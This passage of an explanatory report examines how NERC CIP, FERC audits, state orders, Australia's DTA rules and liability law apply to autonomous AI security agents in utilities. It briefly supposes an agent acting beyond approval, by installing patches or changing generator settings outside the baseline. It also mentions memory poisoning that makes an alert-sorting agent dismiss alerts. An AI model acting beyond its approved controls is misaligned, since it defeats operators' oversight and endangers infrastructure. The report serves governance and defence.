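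CIP-007 gives the company up to 35 days between checks for new security patches, then another 35 days to install an applicable patch or write a plan to reduce the risk without it. The company can therefore comply without letting an agent install anything overnight. The agent could save time by tracking new patches and drafting the plans, without having control of the server.

The hardest rule for an autonomous agent to follow is in CIP-010-4, which requires a recorded baseline of each important system's software, open network ports and patches. The company must authorise any change to that baseline, work out beforehand which security controls the change could affect, and check them afterwards. For the most critical systems, it must also test the change first. An agent that installed a patch on its own initiative would probably put the company in breach. The company might be able to authorise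 routine patches as a group, but it would still have to do the checks and keep records.

The baseline can miss some of an agent's most dangerous actions. It does not include a generator's output setting, so an agent could change that setting without triggering CIP-010, although other grid standards may apply. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) warns that a vendor can also change an agent's behavior by updating its model, without changing the baseline. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* (2026) suggests reviewing an agent's approval whenever it gets a new model, wider permissions or new connections, or when someone removes a human approval step. Such reviews are sensible, but the standards do not explicitly require them.

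FERC's closest statement on AI agents is a staff report on its 2026 audits, released in October (FERC, 2026). According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026), auditors found AI tools increasingly common in networks subject to the CIP standards. Companies generally controlled the tools but managed their access in different ways. The staff report, which calls these tools "super intelligence", connects them to the access rules in CIP-004-7. Its examples are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which resemble an analyst's assistant more than an agent that patches servers.

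The report creates no new standard. Such reports also do not bind the commission; FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) states this about the previous edition. The report still gives grid companies a good idea of what auditors will ask about.

The 2026 report also found that in some cases a parent company or contractor controlled several companies' power generation from one place. Each company had rated its own systems as low-impact, but together the systems met the threshold for medium impact, which brings stricter rules. FERC did not link this finding to AI, but one vendor's agent with control over many small power plants could create the same problem, because a single bad decision could affect all of them.

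New standards are coming slowly. FERC approved 11 updated CIP standards in March 2026, but their purpose was to accommodate virtualisation, not to regulate AI. Virtualisation lets one physical machine run several virtual computers. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president quoted by the American Public Power Association, said grid operations were "evolving faster than the scope and cadence of standards development". NERC is now reviewing the standards for gaps. Texas RE (2026), one of its regional partners, describes a process that starts with a list of credible risks and ends with recommended controls.

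State regulators can act sooner. New York ordered 12 electric, gas and water utilities to report by 16 November 2026 all their uses of AI and how they govern them, according to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* (2026). The regulators were concerned that a "growing dependency" creates new risks for critical infrastructure, Walton reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026). The utilities' reports should show how many of them use security agents. Industry surveys have measured such use poorly.

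### Australia's standard for its own agencies

Australia has written rules specifically for AI agents, but they cover only the agents its government agencies use, so a private power company has no duty to follow them. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the government on technology, published the rules in June 2026 as an addendum to its AI technical standard (DTA, 2026). The DTA calls the addendum guidance, but words the main points as things agencies "must" do.

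The DTA tells agencies to make a person accountable for an agent's decisions, even when the agent makes them alone over many steps. Agencies must also keep a human in the loop or on the loop. A department could therefore let an agent isolate laptops without prior approval if someone watched it and could step in. The DTA also suggests real-time monitoring and a way for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions, but it leaves agencies to decide which actions those are.

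The DTA also wants agents to explain their decisions, and suggests prompting a model to "think step-by-step" and recording the result. This record may help an investigator, but it does not replace independent logs of what the agent did. The DTA further recommends that agencies be able to audit an agent's memory and that they protect it from tampering. This is useful for an alert sorter that learns from past cases, because an attacker who planted a false memory could make it dismiss later alerts.

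### Who answers for a harmful automatic action

An AI agent cannot pay a fine or appear in court, so a regulator or an injured person has to pursue a company or a person. Regulators will usually start with the operator, because the duties under NIS2 and the CIP standards belong to it even when a vendor's agent makes the mistake. After the 2025 audits, FERC staff advised grid companies to check the compliance work that third parties do for them, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025).

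If a tool is high-risk, its vendor has direct duties under the AI Act because, as the provider, it is responsible for the design. But the vendor may not know that its product will be used in a critical plant. McCann FitzGerald explains that, under the draft guidelines, an operator does not have to tell the vendor that it is a critical entity and can instead ask for high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents. An operator that leaves out this request could get a product that was not designed for the required oversight.

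The contract matters most in deciding how the operator and the vendor divide losses. Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at an amount tied to the customer's fees. If a water company pays €200,000 a year for an agent that causes €5 million in losses, a cap of one year's fees would leave the company with €4.8 million to cover, unless an exception applied.

The CrowdStrike outage has tested such a cap. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over losses it put at more than $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited the company's liability to single-digit millions. Delta said it had turned off automatic updates and received the faulty one anyway. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue claims including gross negligence and computer trespass. The judge did not decide who was at fault, but the ruling shows that a cap may not end a dispute. A customer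 whose security agent malfunctioned after an unannounced model update could make a similar argument, so an operator should negotiate the terms for updates as carefully as the cap.

An operator is also unlikely to escape responsibility by blaming the agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger the chatbot had misinformed about fares. The sum was small and the ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would be hard to dispute in a case about an agent that a company had chosen to connect to its network.

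People outside the contract may have a separate claim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Someone made ill by a wrong chlorine dose might sue the agent's maker. The water company could not use the directive to recover its own business losses.

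Managers face the most direct personal risk under NIS2. They are more likely to be held responsible for failing to oversee security than for a single case in which the agent wrongly isolates a computer. A board that can show why it allowed the agent to act, which computers it exempted and who could stop the agent at night would have a much better defence than one that learned of the feature after an outage. The directive's provisions on personal liability are aimed at people who run or represent the company, so they would not normally apply to an analyst who approved the agent's action.
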